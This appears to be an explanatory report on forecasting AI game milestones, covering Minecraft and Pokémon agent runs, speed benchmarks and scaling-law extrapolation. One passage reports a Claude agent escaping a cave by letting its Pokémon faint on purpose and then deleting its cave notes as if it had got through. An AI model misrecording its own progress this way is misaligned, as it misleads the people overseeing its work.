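If the world model predicts the game inaccurately, the agent learns skills that don't work in Minecraft. To test the model's accuracy, the researchers had a person play inside the predicted world and attempt 16 tasks, such as building a wall or rowing a boat. The person completed 14, compared with five in the best rival model. But the model based its predictions on only the last 9.6 seconds of play, so the world could change if the player looked away for longer.

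Dreamer 4 used mouse and keyboard and saw only the screen. In 1,000 hour-long episodes in the real game, it made a stone pickaxe in more than 90%, made an iron pickaxe in 29% and obtained a diamond in 0.7%. It followed a fixed list of prompts that specified which item to pursue next. An imitation agent built on Gemma 3, a Google language model that can read images, made an iron pickaxe in 11% of episodes. The version of VPT trained only to imitate videos, without reinforcement learning, mostly got no further than sticks.

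Hafner and colleagues say that Dreamer 4 beat this VPT agent with 100 times less data. They count VPT's data as 270,000 hours, which is the amount before filtering. OpenAI trained on 70,000 hours, about 28 times as much as Dreamer 4 used.

### Several dates for the same milestone

The table gives the earliest known report of a diamond under each condition.

| Condition | Date | Agent | Success rate |
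|---|---|---|---|
| Any learning method | June 2020 | ForgER | About 1 in 1,500 episodes (ForgER++) |
| Contest's limit of eight million steps, but outside the contest | September 2020 | Align-RUDDER | Mined a diamond; not tested in the contest |
| In a contest, with any method | June to September 2021 | WinOrGoHome | 21 of 100 episodes |
| Human-like controls | June 2022 | VPT | Almost 20% of 10-minute episodes |
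| No human data | January 2023 | DreamerV3 | 0.4% of 30-minute episodes |
| Recorded data only | September 2025 | Dreamer 4 | 0.7% of 60-minute episodes |
| In a contest, under the strict rules | Not by the end of the 2021 contest | None | None |

The earliest and latest dates are five years and three months apart. A 2019 forecast that an agent would find the first diamond in mid-2022 would have been two years late judged by the first row, exactly right by the fourth and three years early by the sixth. Except for the 2021 contest, the dates are publication dates, so the agents found the diamonds somewhat earlier.

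The first row is the least certain because it rests on the researchers' own claim and covers only agents that learn. Hobbyists may have written diamond-mining bots before 2020, since a script that can read the game's block data doesn't have to search for ore.

A later date doesn't necessarily mean a harder task either. Dreamer 4's developers proposed the recordings-only challenge and met it in the same paper, so the September 2025 date partly reflects when somebody took up the problem. The success rates also don't form a trend. Dreamer 4 was not allowed to practise in the game, so it found diamonds far less often than VPT had three years earlier, even though its episodes were six times as long.

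### The Ender Dragon

Players usually count killing the Ender Dragon as beating Minecraft, though the game has no compulsory ending. Getting a diamond requires only a trip underground, but the dragon lives in a separate dimension called the End. To get there, a player builds a portal to another dimension, the Nether, and collects materials from two kinds of monster to make Eyes of Ender. When thrown, these fly towards an underground stronghold, where the player may need as many as 12 of them to open the portal to the End. Ten crystals on tall pillars keep healing the dragon until the player destroys them.

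In 2022, MineDojo's developers listed the dragon among the moonshot goals for their Minecraft research platform. Jeff Clune, who helped develop VPT, told Scientific American in April 2025 that the dragon was an even bigger target than the diamond. Three teams or individuals reported dragon kills by AI agents in September and October 2026.

| Date | Player | Help and information | World | Evidence |
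|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | Scripted bot by a Reddit user | Hand-written behaviour | Not stated | Video of the final fight only; full playthrough unconfirmed |
| 15 September 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 37 ready-made Minecraft tools | Normal difficulty | Developer's account |
| 20 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra with Jev | Mineflayer, game data, known coordinates | Peaceful difficulty; world and route chosen in advance | Developer's account, with published code |
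| October 2026 (published) | Four Gemini 4 Argon agents | Mineflayer, including hidden game data | Easy difficulty; random world | Google DeepMind's paper, based on a server log |

The scripted bot appears in Sportskeeda's *Minecraft Redditor uses bot to kill Ender Dragon*. The 47-second video shows it blowing up beds beside the dragon, a trick human speedrunners also use. The bot's maker said it could play the whole game from the start, but the video doesn't show this. If the claim is true, a program beat Minecraft four years before any language model did.

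The Claude agent took 3 hours and 56 minutes, made 388 tool calls and died once, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind says four AI agents beat Minecraft in 27 hours*. Its developer, AI Bengineering, says nobody intervened after the opening prompt and that the run cost about $93. However, the developer had already done part of the work by giving the agent 37 high-level tools.

The run with GPT-6 Astra and Jev, the decision model from the Pokémon Red run, lasted 8 minutes and 43 seconds. Astra made the plans and Jev picked the next action from a list. *AIがマイクラのラスボスを8分43秒で討伐* (2026) reports that the developer, Ronak Malde, chose the world and the route beforehand and gave the agent known coordinates. The run was also played on Peaceful difficulty, where ordinary hostile monsters don't attack. The short time is therefore weak evidence about how an agent would cope in an unfamiliar world.

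Google DeepMind's run is the best documented of the three. Faldor and colleagues put four agents into a new world, told them to defeat the dragon and gave them no strategy or ready-made tools beyond Mineflayer and its route-finding plugin. The agents wrote 2,783 programs in 27 hours and 14 minutes. They opened the portal to the End after about 13 hours and spent most of the remaining 14 learning to fight the dragon. About 21 hours in, one agent worked out that the crystals were healing the dragon and that a player could reach them by stacking dirt. The agents destroyed all ten crystals over the next four hours and 40 minutes, and killed the dragon 39 minutes later.

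The agents had information that human players lack. Mineflayer gave them the exact positions of nearby blocks, even behind solid rock, and they could read the dragon's internal state, including its current phase of behaviour. They also knew a lot about Minecraft from the model's training data. The researchers acknowledge this and claim only the first autonomous completion by agents using just the standard library, without worlds scouted in advance or other game-specific tools written by people. The Claude run completed the game earlier but did not meet those conditions.

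The agents also died 605 times. Infobae's *Gemini de Google logra terminar Minecraft después de 27 horas* (2026) attributes 351 of these deaths to ordinary monsters, 69 to the dragon, 67 to drowning, 57 to falls into the void and 47 to lava. Some of the falls were deliberate, because dying in the End returns a player to their bed at home. On average, each agent died about every 11 minutes. In MineRL, death ended the attempt, so a team that died this often would have had little chance of finishing a 27-hour task under that rule. The Gemini agents could return, recover their belongings and apply what they had learned, so their success shows that they could recover from mistakes but is little evidence of whether they could avoid them.

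Like any first completion, this single run is weak evidence of reliability. But it was the first run the researchers launched, so they did not pick it as the best of many attempts.

None of the three AI agents played from the screen with a mouse and keyboard, which Faldor and colleagues describe as much harder. As of late 2026, no agent appears to have beaten the dragon that way, so anyone betting on the dragon in a prediction market needs to know which controls count. Agents first obtained a diamond with human-like controls two years after they did so with simplified ones. Lumine 2's run through Cyberpunk 2077 using only screen images suggests the delay could be shorter for the dragon, although Cyberpunk marks the player's next objective on a map and Minecraft doesn't.

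## Public runs of Pokémon by language models, 2025 to 2026

Minecraft researchers mostly published after their agents had succeeded, whereas developers of Pokémon-playing agents streamed the attempts live. Viewers could therefore follow an agent for months and try to predict when it would finish. Most of these agents played Pokémon Red or Blue, two nearly identical versions of one game. To finish it, a player must win badges from eight gyms, cross a cave called Victory Road, and defeat four trainers (the Elite Four) and then a rival.

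### From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Fable 5

Anthropic streamed its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet playing Pokémon Red in early 2025. GamesRadar's *An AI is trying to teach itself Pokemon Red* reported that Anthropic's older models had wandered aimlessly or got stuck in loops. Claude 3.7 needed about 35,000 actions to reach the area of the third gym, and in one run it got past that gym. After more than a month it still had not finished the game, according to Tom's Guide's *Claude AI has been continously playing Pokémon Red for over a month*.

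Some of Claude's failures had little to do with the game's difficulty. Engadget's *Claude isn't a great Pokémon player, and that's okay* describes how the agent escaped from Mt. Moon, an early cave, by deliberately letting all its Pokémon faint, which sends the player back to a healing centre. It then deleted its notes on the cave, as if it had got through. Another promising run ended in a loop because the agent did not realise it had to talk to a character called Bill. *So how well is Claude playing Pokemon?* (2025) judged that it played worse than a six-year-old would. A reader, Sam Marks, replied that people are too confident about how well children play, since at eight or nine he had failed to find the way out of the first room.

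Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Blue on 2 May 2025, after 813 hours. Joel Zhang, who ran the stream, then finalized the harness and started again on 22 May. The second run took 406.5 hours, even though the agent went through an optional dungeon that *Gemini 2.5* describes as probably the hardest in the game. Zhang had also switched to a newer version of the model and rewritten part of the prompt, so it is unclear how much of the reduction in time came from starting with a finished harness.

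Agents using OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 finished Red later in 2025. The first Claude model to finish it was Opus 4.7, in May 2026. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 had got stuck in Victory Road. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Fable 5, had beaten FireRed, a 2004 remake of Red, with a "minimal, vision-only harness". The announcement includes a time-lapse video but does not give the number of steps, hours or attempts.

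| Model | Game | Outcome | Reported effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Red | Not finished | About 35,000 actions to the third gym's area |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, first run | Blue | Finished 2 May 2025 | 813 hours |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, second run | Blue | Finished | 406.5 hours |
| GPT-5 | Red | Finished in 2025 | 6,470 steps |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Red | Stuck in Victory Road | At least 230,000 steps |
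| Claude Opus 4.6 | Red | Stuck in Victory Road | About 30,000 steps to reach it |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Red | Finished May 2026 | Fewer steps than earlier Claude runs, but with more button presses allowed per step |
| Claude Fable 5 | FireRed | Finished by 9 June 2026 | Not published |

### What each harness supplied

Although Gemini appeared to be much better at Pokémon than Claude in spring 2025, Bradshaw (2025), in *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?*, compared the two harnesses and found that Gemini got more help. Both models were bad at reading the game's screen, but Gemini received detailed text labels and a text version of a map, while Claude mostly relied on a screenshot overlaid with a grid of coordinates. Claude arguably had the better pathfinding tool, which walked the character to any reachable spot the model picked on the screen. Asked why Gemini had been more successful,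 Zhang answered, "Better framework, in my opinion."

Zhang's harness handled much of the agent's memory. Whenever the agent saw a new tile, the harness added it to a permanent map that recorded each tile's type and number of visits. Every 100 turns, the harness replaced the recent history with a summary, and every 1,000 turns it compressed the summaries. Every 25 turns, another copy of Gemini reviewed the play and pointed out apparent mistakes.

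Zhang added the helper for boulder puzzles partway through Victory Road, when the agent had solved two of the four puzzles there and was making slow progress on the others. The first run is evidence that Gemini could finish Blue with a developer watching and building tools for whatever slowed it down. The second run had no changes partway through, so it is better evidence of what the agent could do by itself. The developer's help did not always work. Bradshaw reports that in an earlier maze, Zhang told the model directly to stay on one floor and solve it, but the model left the floor anyway.

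Performance also depended on the model. In the same harness, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash often failed to find even simple paths and could not match Gemini 2.5 Pro on long ones.

Later developers gave their models less help in most respects. David Hershey, who runs the Claude stream at Anthropic, removed hints about the graphics and a second copy of Claude that had criticised the first one's play. Before Opus 4.7's run, he also added tools that let the model zoom in on part of the screen, save screenshots and press more buttons in one step. In early 2026 a Gemini agent finished Blue without the map and the ready-made helpers, although it could still write its own route-finding programs.

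| Run | What the model received | Other help |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Screenshot with coordinate grid; text from the game's memory | Pathfinding tool, notes, a critic model |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Screenshot; text from the game's memory; map of explored tiles | Summaries, goal list, a critic model, helpers for paths and boulders |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Screenshot with walkable tiles marked | Notes, zoom, saved screenshots |
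| Claude Fable 5 | Screenshot only | No maps or navigation aids; the rest of the harness is unpublished |

The result in the last row seems the most impressive. Engadget's *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model* contrasts Fable 5 with Claude 3.7, which needed the overlay to interpret the pixel art and had to work out its position again after every move. But Anthropic's claim is hard to assess without knowing how many attempts Fable 5 made or how the harness stored its memory.

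### Why the numbers are not comparable

The developers set up their steps differently, so the step counts for GPT-5 (6,470) and an unfinished Claude run (230,000) don't show that GPT-5 was at least 35 times as good.

For *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased on the Fable 5 launch page*, Hu (2026) built a harness to match Anthropic's description and had Fable 5 play a Chinese translation of FireRed. Fable 5 won the first badge in 1,785 steps, averaging 3.3 button presses per step, or about 5,900 in all. At one press per step, the same play would have taken more than three times as many steps. In Hu's informal tests, Opus 4.8 never pressed more than three buttons in a step, and a small open model usually pressed one.

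The same problem affects comparisons between Claude models. Opus 4.7 took fewer steps partly because of the harness, in which Hershey let it press more buttons per step. One viewer suspected that it needed more button presses than Opus 4.6 to get equally far.

Counting button presses instead would solve only part of the problem, because a pathfinding tool can turn one decision into dozens of presses. Hours depend on how fast the model runs. Gemini 2.5 Flash took each action much faster than 2.5 Pro but needed more of them, so ranking by actions exaggerates its weakness and ranking by hours partly hides it. When Gemini 3 Pro later completed a Pokémon game in 173 hours, there was no way to compare that with Opus 4.6's 30,000 steps to Victory Road. The *Gemini 2.5* report recommends looking at actions together with time or cost, but few developers publish all three.

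Comparisons are safest within one run, or between runs that share a harness and a game.

### Silph Co., Cinnabar Mansion and Victory Road

Opus 4.5's run shows how unevenly an agent can progress through a game even when the harness stays the same.

| Part of the game | Steps taken by Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| Start of the game to Silph Co. | 29,000 (about 1,000 of them in Mt. Moon) |
| Silph Co. | Just over 50,000 |
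| Safari Zone | 8,000 |
| Cinnabar Mansion | 112,000 |

Silph Co. is an eleven-storey office building where the player must find a key card on the floor. Opus 4.5 treated items on the floor as worthless and often mistook the card for a person it could ignore. It searched the building for weeks before picking up the card for no apparent reason. In Cinnabar Mansion, the player presses switches that open some barriers and close others. Opus 4.5 couldn't work out which switch did what and filled its notes with wrong conclusions.

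These two buildings took up about 70% of the 230,000 steps, which surprised viewers. They had dreaded the Safari Zone, where the game removes the player after 500 paces, but Opus 4.5 got through it fairly smoothly thanks to careful notes. Gemini 2.5 Pro had needed 17 attempts there in its first run and five in its second.

Opus 4.6 then reached Victory Road in about 30,000 steps, less than a sixth of the at least 199,000 that Opus 4.5 had used on the same stretch. It stayed in Victory Road for months, though one might have expected it to finish within days or weeks given its earlier pace.

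The cave's puzzles require the player to push boulders onto switches in the floor. Opus 4.6 solved the first by pushing the boulder to every tile it could reach. The later puzzles had many more possible positions, which made this method less practical, and the agent began to doubt that there was a switch.

One explanation is poor vision. A switch in Red is a small circle on a blocky floor tile, and Opus 4.5 and 4.6 usually pushed boulders around as if they couldn't see the switches. Opus 4.7 could see them, even without the new zoom tool, and it finished the game.

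Some viewers blamed poor reasoning instead. They pointed out that Opus 4.6 often described the tile as unusual but then dismissed it as an item or a decoration. It once wrote down what a switch looked like, which helped it solve later puzzles until it deleted the note while tidying its files. A player who needs somewhere to put a boulder should try the odd-looking tile first, even without recognising it as a switch.

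Results from other models suggest that better vision alone would not have made the puzzles easy. Gemini 2.5 Pro received its map as text, so it depended much less on seeing the screen, but it still slowed down at the third and fourth puzzles. In one of them, the player has to push a boulder across the whole floor while ignoring nearer switches and exits. *Research Notes* (2025) tested Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 in a single harness and found that hardly any model could build a usable map of an area, even from data read directly from the game's memory. However, those models were older than Opus 4.6, and Opus 4.7's success right after an improvement in vision is evidence that vision mattered. Both weaknesses probably played a part. Running Opus 4.6 with the switches labelled in text would help separate the two, but nobody appears to have published such a test.

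Luck may also have played a part. Earlier Claude agents often used Dig, a move that takes the player out of a cave and resets its puzzles. Opus 4.7 had no Pokémon that could learn Dig when it found the item that teaches the move, and it later threw the item away to make room. Viewers disagreed about how much this helped.

### Why smooth progress did not date the finish

The time to finish a game is the sum of the times for its obstacles, and a single obstacle can take longer than all the others combined. Opus 4.6's speed up to Victory Road was good evidence that it had the skills needed up to that point, but much weaker evidence of how it would handle puzzles that required a new skill. Forecasters also could not adjust an older Claude model's time for Victory Road to account for the improvement, because no Claude model had ever got through.

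Suppose an agent solves a puzzle mainly by trial and error, with a 1% chance of success in every 1,000 steps. It will need 100,000 steps on average, but the spread is huge:

| Probability of having solved the puzzle | Steps |
|---|---|
| 10% | About 10,000 |
| 50% | About 69,000 |
| 90% | About 229,000 |

If the agent has already failed for 50,000 steps, the expected remaining wait is still 100,000 steps, because the failures have not brought it any closer to success. A real agent may finish sooner if it keeps good notes, or later if, for example, it records a false conclusion and relies on it. Gemini once spent four hours trapped on a cycling road before escaping with Fly, a move that carries the player to another town. A forecaster who watched the first three hours would have had no good way to tell how close it was to escaping.

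The average time of completed runs is also biased towards fast runs, because it leaves out those that ended before the agent completed the game. When a new Claude model came out, Hershey usually reset the game and switched to it. Opus 4.5's run ended about two weeks after the agent entered Victory Road, so its completion time is censored, meaning we know only that it would have been longer than the run.

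The resets also made the date of Claude's first completion depend on Anthropic's release schedule. A viewer predicting in March 2026 when Claude would beat Red had to estimate when the next model would be released and whether it would handle the switches better. Opus 4.6's progress through the first seven gyms provided little evidence about either.

An interviewee, apparently from Anthropic, said in Engadget's 2025 article that Claude might beat the game after getting only a little better. *On Getting Unstuck* (2026) describes roughly that happening, with Claude improving steadily at several things until it was just good enough for the last hurdles. But closing the gap took more than a year and several new models. Even when forecasters know that the remaining gap is small, they can't predict when a model will finish unless they also know how fast the relevant skill is improving.

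Hu's estimate of the cost of a complete Fable 5 run shows how rough such extrapolations are. The agent played 2,000 steps for $73.50, and Hu projected that finishing would take tens of thousands of steps and a low four-figure sum. Hu based this partly on the game's clock, which the agent had advanced by about 19 minutes, compared with 25 hours for a human playthrough. Taken literally, this ratio implies about 158,000 steps and $5,800. *The Brave Wanderer* (2026), Hu's follow-up, puts the same run at about 10% of the main story, which implies 20,000 steps and $735. The two estimates differ by a factor of eight, and both assume that the agent would keep its early pace through Silph Co. and Victory Road.

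A single finished run is weak evidence of reliability, as with other first completions. Gemini 2.5 Pro's two completions are somewhat stronger evidence, though Zhang was improving the harness during the first.

### Memorised walkthroughs

Red, Blue and FireRed are among the most thoroughly documented games on the internet, and language models' training data includes the guides. Early on, Gemini got further than Claude partly because it had learned that the way out of one city was past a tree on the east side. It is therefore hard to tell from a completed run how well an agent can find its way through an unfamiliar world.

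Hu's FireRed log shows that Fable 5 evidently relied on what it remembered about Pokémon. In step 78, it wrote in its notes that it should fetch "Oak's Parcel" from a shop in the next city, but the game did not mention the parcel until step 219. The model also predicted which Pokémon its rival would choose. Hu's prompt had told it not to rely on its memory of Pokémon. The early Claude harness gave a similar instruction, according to *Claude Plays Pokemon* (2025).

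Hu tested how the agent would perform without a guide by giving the same model and harness a fan-made game called Pokémon Team Rocket Edition. It uses FireRed's engine but has a new story, and guides to it are scarce. Both runs lasted 2,000 steps.

| Measure | FireRed | Team Rocket Edition |
|---|---|---|
| Progress in human playing time | 2.5 to 3 hours | 40 to 60 minutes |
| Cost | $73.50 | $113.44 |
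| Times the model described itself as blocked | 264 | 905 |

In the fan-made game, the agent walked past a healing centre at step 456. More than 1,000 steps later, a character asked it to go there, but it could not find the building.

The comparison suggests that memorised knowledge helps a lot, but Hu points out that the fan-made game also has more difficult maps. Other runs leave the question partly open. Fable 5 failed to cross an early route in Pokémon Crystal in 763 steps, although Crystal is an official game with plenty of guides. Hu attributes this to the model remembering only the outline of Crystal's plot. *Fable 5 Plays Pokémon Sapphire Vision-Only* reports that the model showed detailed knowledge of Pokémon Sapphire, which is set in another region, and progressed faster than in FireRed. However, Hu had changed the instructions between those two runs and removed the advice on how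 many buttons to press.

Memorised knowledge can also slow an agent down. In Red and Blue, a guard lets the player pass in exchange for a drink from a vending machine. In the remakes he wants tea, which does not exist in the originals. Gemini 2.5 Pro spent many hours looking for the tea in Blue. For the second run, Zhang told the model to act as a complete newcomer, which seems to have prevented some of these mix-ups but may also have cost it useful knowledge. Claude models mistook a healing centre for a shop because it had a blue roof, the colour of shops in later games.

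A better test would keep the controls and graphics of a familiar game but change its geography. *GameBoyWorlds* (2026) comes close to this with Pokémon Brown and Pokémon Prism, fan-made games built on Red and Crystal. Brown has a new region and adds a type of Pokémon that changes which attacks work well, so some of what a model remembers about Red would mislead it. Until agents have finished games like these, the completions of Red and Blue are a poor guide to when an agent will finish a game that few people have written about.

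### Measuring speed instead of completion

Once several agents can finish a game, completion no longer distinguishes between them. SpeedrunBench, published in October 2026, measures how quickly agents reach a goal and compares their times with the best human time. In Pokémon, the goal is the first badge. Fujinuma and colleagues ran all models in the same harness and counted game frames, at about 60 per second.

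| Player | Frames to the first badge | Approximate game time |
|---|---|---|
| Human record | 40,435 | 11 minutes |
| Claude Opus 5 | 160,021 | 45 minutes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 283,474 | 1 hour 19 minutes |
| Grok 4.6 | 477,140 | 2 hours 13 minutes |

A yes/no test would score the three models the same, although Grok 4.6 took three times as long as Opus 5. Measuring time in frames also avoids the problem that steps can include different numbers of button presses. A forecaster could track these times from one model to the next, whereas a completion happens only once.

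The benchmark also tests whether agents can improve an existing route. Each model received a recording of every button press in Opus 5's run and had 200 rounds to edit it, replaying the game after each edit. No model made the run more than 1% faster, though the human record shows that it could be four times as fast. In a simple platform game, most models did far better when they built a route from scratch than when they started from a slow one. Finding a route and making it efficient are evidently different skills, and data on completed runs only cover whether a model can find a route.

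Fujinuma and colleagues also used Tuxemon, an open-source game similar to Pokémon but less widely documented, to check for memorised knowledge. Four of the ten models never produced a working route to Tuxemon's first gym, while all ten did so in Pokémon. A model's rank in one game did not predict its rank in the other (correlation −0.18). The researchers consider this consistent with memorisation, but the correlation is weak evidence because, with ten models, the true value could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.7 and 0.5. The Pokémon results were also all within 1% of the starting route, so their ranking may be mostly noise.

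SpeedrunBench's Pokémon task stops at the first badge, which is its main limitation for forecasting when a model will finish the game. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 both passed that point long before they got stuck, and a fast time to the first gym would not have revealed that they would struggle with the switches in Victory Road.

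## Extrapolating from measured progress

Measures such as the average score in MineRL or the time to the first Pokémon badge change with every new agent. If those changes follow a pattern, a forecaster can extend it to a milestone that no agent has reached.

### From a curve to a date

The forecaster chooses a measure, fits a curve to its past values, decides which value counts as success and reads off when the curve gets there. For a straight line,

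y(t) = a + b·t

t* = (y* − a) / b

where y(t) is the measure after t years, a is its value today, b is its gain per year, y* is the value that counts as success and t* is the number of years until the line reaches it. If the best score in a game is 40 today and rises by 10 a year, it will reach 70 in three years.

Most of the error in that date comes from the slope b, the yearly gain in score. If b is between 7.5 and 15 points, the date is two to four years away. Misjudging the score needed for success by 5 points moves the date by 5/b years, which is half a year at the estimated 10 points a year but five years at 1 point a year.

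Many AI measures grow by a constant factor instead:

h(t) = h₀ · 2^(t/d)

t* = d · log₂(h*/h₀)

Here h₀ is today's value, d is the doubling time and h* is the success level. The starting value can matter a great deal. The forecast *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* uses such a curve to estimate when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. The quantity it extrapolates is the factor by which AI speeds up coding, minus one. One of the forecasters puts today's speed-up at 2x but considers 1.04x something like a lower bound. These give starting values of 1 and 0.04, so the lower one puts the milestone 4.6 doublings later.

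### Brundage's Atari forecasts

The clearest early test of extrapolation in games used several dozen old Atari titles. Researchers score an agent on each game as a percentage, where 0% is random play and 100% is the score of a professional games tester, then take the median or mean over all the games. In April 2016 Miles Brundage, who studies AI policy, plotted the best published medians and means and extended each with a straight line and an exponential curve to estimate the score at a chosen date. In May he predicted a median of 190% to 250% by the end of the year, and two DeepMind papers reported medians at roughly the bottom and top of that range.

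In January 2017, Brundage made new forecasts with probabilities, and a year later he scored them in *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (Brundage, 2018). He asked Marc Bellemare, an expert on Atari agents, to help judge the results.

| Forecast for the end of 2017 | Probability | Best result | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median between 300% and 500% | 80% | 434% | True |
| Median between 400% and 500% | 60% | 434% | True |
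| Mean between 1,500% and 4,000% | 60% | Over 1,500% | True |
| Over 120% in Montezuma's Revenge | 70% | No reliable result | False |

The 434% came from Ape-X, a system in which many copies of an agent play at once and send their most useful experiences to a central learner. It used far more computing power than earlier agents. Among agents with resources comparable to those of 2016, Rainbow had the best median, at 223%. Bellemare thought all three score forecasts would have been wrong if the agents had been compared at equal compute. He added that the Ape-X results were partly a measure of the resources available to AI researchers.

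Brundage reported a Brier score of 0.22 for all his 2017 forecasts, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50%. However, one of the 12 terms in his sum is a sub-prediction he had said he would leave out. Without it, the score is 0.21. The three trend-based score forecasts have a Brier score of 0.12 and the other eight 0.25, which supports his conclusion that he did better when he extended a trend than when he relied on a few optimistic experts or on how fashionable a field was. But if one counts those three as false because of the extra compute, their score worsens to 0.45 and the total to 0.30.

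Brundage's forecast of 190% to 250% for 2016 was also only a qualified success. According to his later review, the best median that year was about 150% with the same settings for every game and about 250% with settings tuned for each game. By those figures, his forecast was right only if tuned agents counted.

The trend also did not help him with Montezuma's Revenge, where the player must explore a lot before earning any points. One training run in 2016 had scored well over 120%, but other runs of the same system did not repeat the result. OpenAI later built a system that beat humans at the game and usually found 22 of the first level's 24 rooms, according to GamesBeat's *OpenAI made a system that's better at Montezuma's Revenge than humans*.

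A median score can rise for years while the hardest games stay out of reach. The best Atari median was above the human tester's level by the end of 2016, but no system beat the human baseline in all 57 games until DeepMind's Agent57 did in 2020, according to Grace's *Atari early* (2020). Forecasting that milestone would have required tracking the score in the worst game, which would have barely changed for most of the period.

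### Replacing time with compute

A trend over time reflects both better methods and more computation, as the Ape-X result did. Researchers can separate the two by holding the method fixed and measuring how performance changes with training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The resulting formulas, called scaling laws, give the compute needed to reach a particular level of performance. A forecaster then has to estimate when someone will train an agent with that much compute.

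Game scores are awkward to extrapolate because they can rise unevenly even when an agent learns at a steady rate. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023) gives the example of StarPilot, a simple shooting game. An agent has to learn to aim and dodge to average 5 or 10 points, but then needs little more skill to average 15 or 20.

They replaced the score with what they call intrinsic performance: the least compute with which any model in a family, whatever its size, can reach the same score. An agent that scores 10 points has an intrinsic performance equal to the cheapest known way of training an agent to score 10 points. They found that

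I^(−β) = (N_c/N)^α_N + (E_c/E)^α_E

where I is intrinsic performance, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model), and E is the number of interactions with the game. N_c, E_c, α_N and α_E are positive constants fitted to the results, and β follows from 1/β = 1/α_N + 1/α_E. With unlimited practice, the second term disappears and only the model's size limits performance. With an unlimited model, only practice does.

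The formula also gives the best way to split a compute budget C:

best N ∝ C^(1/(1 + α_N/α_E))

In a one-against-one version of Dota 2, the exponent was about 0.76. A developer with ten times the compute should therefore make the model about 5.8 times as large and train it on 1.7 times as many interactions.

Hilton and colleagues tested whether longer tasks need much more practice. They used a toy task, labelling handwritten digits, in which they could vary how far back the training method looked when assigning credit for a reward. The number of interactions needed to get 99% of labels right rose roughly in a straight line with this horizon. This encouraging result may not carry over to long games, because each digit was independent of the one before and the agent did not have to explore. In Minecraft, an agent has to find its first iron ore before it can learn from the reward for it.

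Intrinsic performance is defined by converting a score into compute using agents that have already reached that score. It therefore has no value for a score no agent has reached, which is its main limitation for predicting when a task will first be completed. For this reason, Hilton and colleagues say that their law can't be extended to unseen performance levels unless the game has some measure that varies smoothly with compute.

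They found one in CoinRun, in which the agent either collects a coin at the end of a level or fails. The measure is the number of failures per success, F, and on the hard setting it follows

F ∝ I^(−0.48)

Reducing F to a tenth of its value thus takes about 120 times the compute, or about 320 times on the easy setting, where the exponent is −0.40. But the researchers left out the early part of training, when F was above 0.5. The law therefore describes agents that already succeed in more than two-thirds of levels. To predict the first success, a forecaster would have to extend it back into the range where it fitted badly.

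### A forecast for NetHack and its result

Tuyls, Madeka and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning in NetHack*, used scaling laws to predict how much training an agent would need to match AutoAscend, the scripted bot that won the 2021 NetHack Challenge. AutoAscend averages about 10,000 points. The researchers trained models of 14 sizes, from 10,000 to 500 million parameters, to copy its actions, using budgets of 10^13 to 10^18 operations. They then fitted these relations to the best model at each budget:

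L ∝ C^(−0.24)

R ∝ L^(−2.42)

L is the loss, which falls as the model gives more probability to the actions AutoAscend took. R is the average game score, and C is compute, about 6·N·D for a model with N parameters trained on D recorded moves. Together, the relations imply that R grows roughly as C^0.58, so doubling the score takes about 3.3 times the compute.

To get a prediction, they set R to 10,000, calculated the loss needed and then the compute required to reach it, and used two methods to divide that compute between model size (N) and data (D). The compute column below is calculated as 6·N·D.

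| Agent | Parameters | Recorded moves | Compute | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction, first method | 43 million | 144 billion | 3.7 × 10^19 | 10,000 |
| Prediction, second method | 17 million | 362 billion | 3.7 × 10^19 | 10,000 |
| Agent actually trained | 30 million | 115 billion | 2.1 × 10^19 | 5,218 as a monk; 2,740 with random characters |

The agent scored about twice as much as the best earlier neural agents but fell well short of AutoAscend. This is an imperfect test of the prediction, because the researchers chose the agent's size from an earlier version of the fit and trained it with only 56% of the compute in the final prediction. According to the fitted relations, that much compute should still have produced about 7,100 points. If the score keeps growing as C^0.58 from the agent's actual result, matching AutoAscend would take 1.7 times the predicted compute based on the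 monk's score, or about five times based on the score with random characters. Tuyls and colleagues suggest that they may not have tuned the training settings enough, or that their budgets were too small to estimate the exponents precisely. They also trained only one such agent, so luck may have affected the result.

The researchers also forecast the model size and number of interactions an agent would need to reach 127,000 points, the human average, if it learned from scratch by reinforcement learning. One method gives 4.4 billion parameters and 13.2 trillion interactions, and the other gives 67 billion parameters and 0.93 trillion interactions. Both require about 5 × 10^23 operations, which is about five million times the largest budget in the reinforcement-learning experiments and was too much for the researchers to test.

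When extrapolating this far, a small error in the exponent produces a large error in the forecast budget. In the fit, R grows as C^0.32. If the true exponent were 0.28, starting from the same score at the largest tested budget, the required budget would be nine times the forecast. If the largest budgets for such agents quadruple every year, that would delay the date by about 19 months.

An agent that matched the human average of 127,000 points in NetHack might still never win the game. Games won by humans average 6.98 million points, so if both averages describe similar players, wins make up at most 2% of the games included in the 127,000 average. An agent could reach the same average by playing every game moderately well and dying in all of them.

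### Ratings that extrapolate better than scores

A more recent study tested its predictions at larger budgets. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Google DeepMind trained agents in StarPilot and in Craftax, a simplified two-dimensional game that combines elements of Minecraft and NetHack. They replaced the average score with an Elo rating, the system used to rank chess players. To rate agents in a single-player game, they had all of them play the same 1,024 game instances and counted the higher scorer in each as the winner of a match. A rating lead of Δ points corresponds to an expected win rate of

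1 / (1 + 10^(−Δ/400))

In Craftax, the best rating followed

Elo = 224 · log₁₀(C) − 1,987

Each tenfold increase in compute should add 224 points, so an agent with ten times the compute of another should beat it about 78% of the time. The researchers fitted this trend to budgets of 10^15 to 10^17 operations and compared it with results at 10^18 and 10^19.

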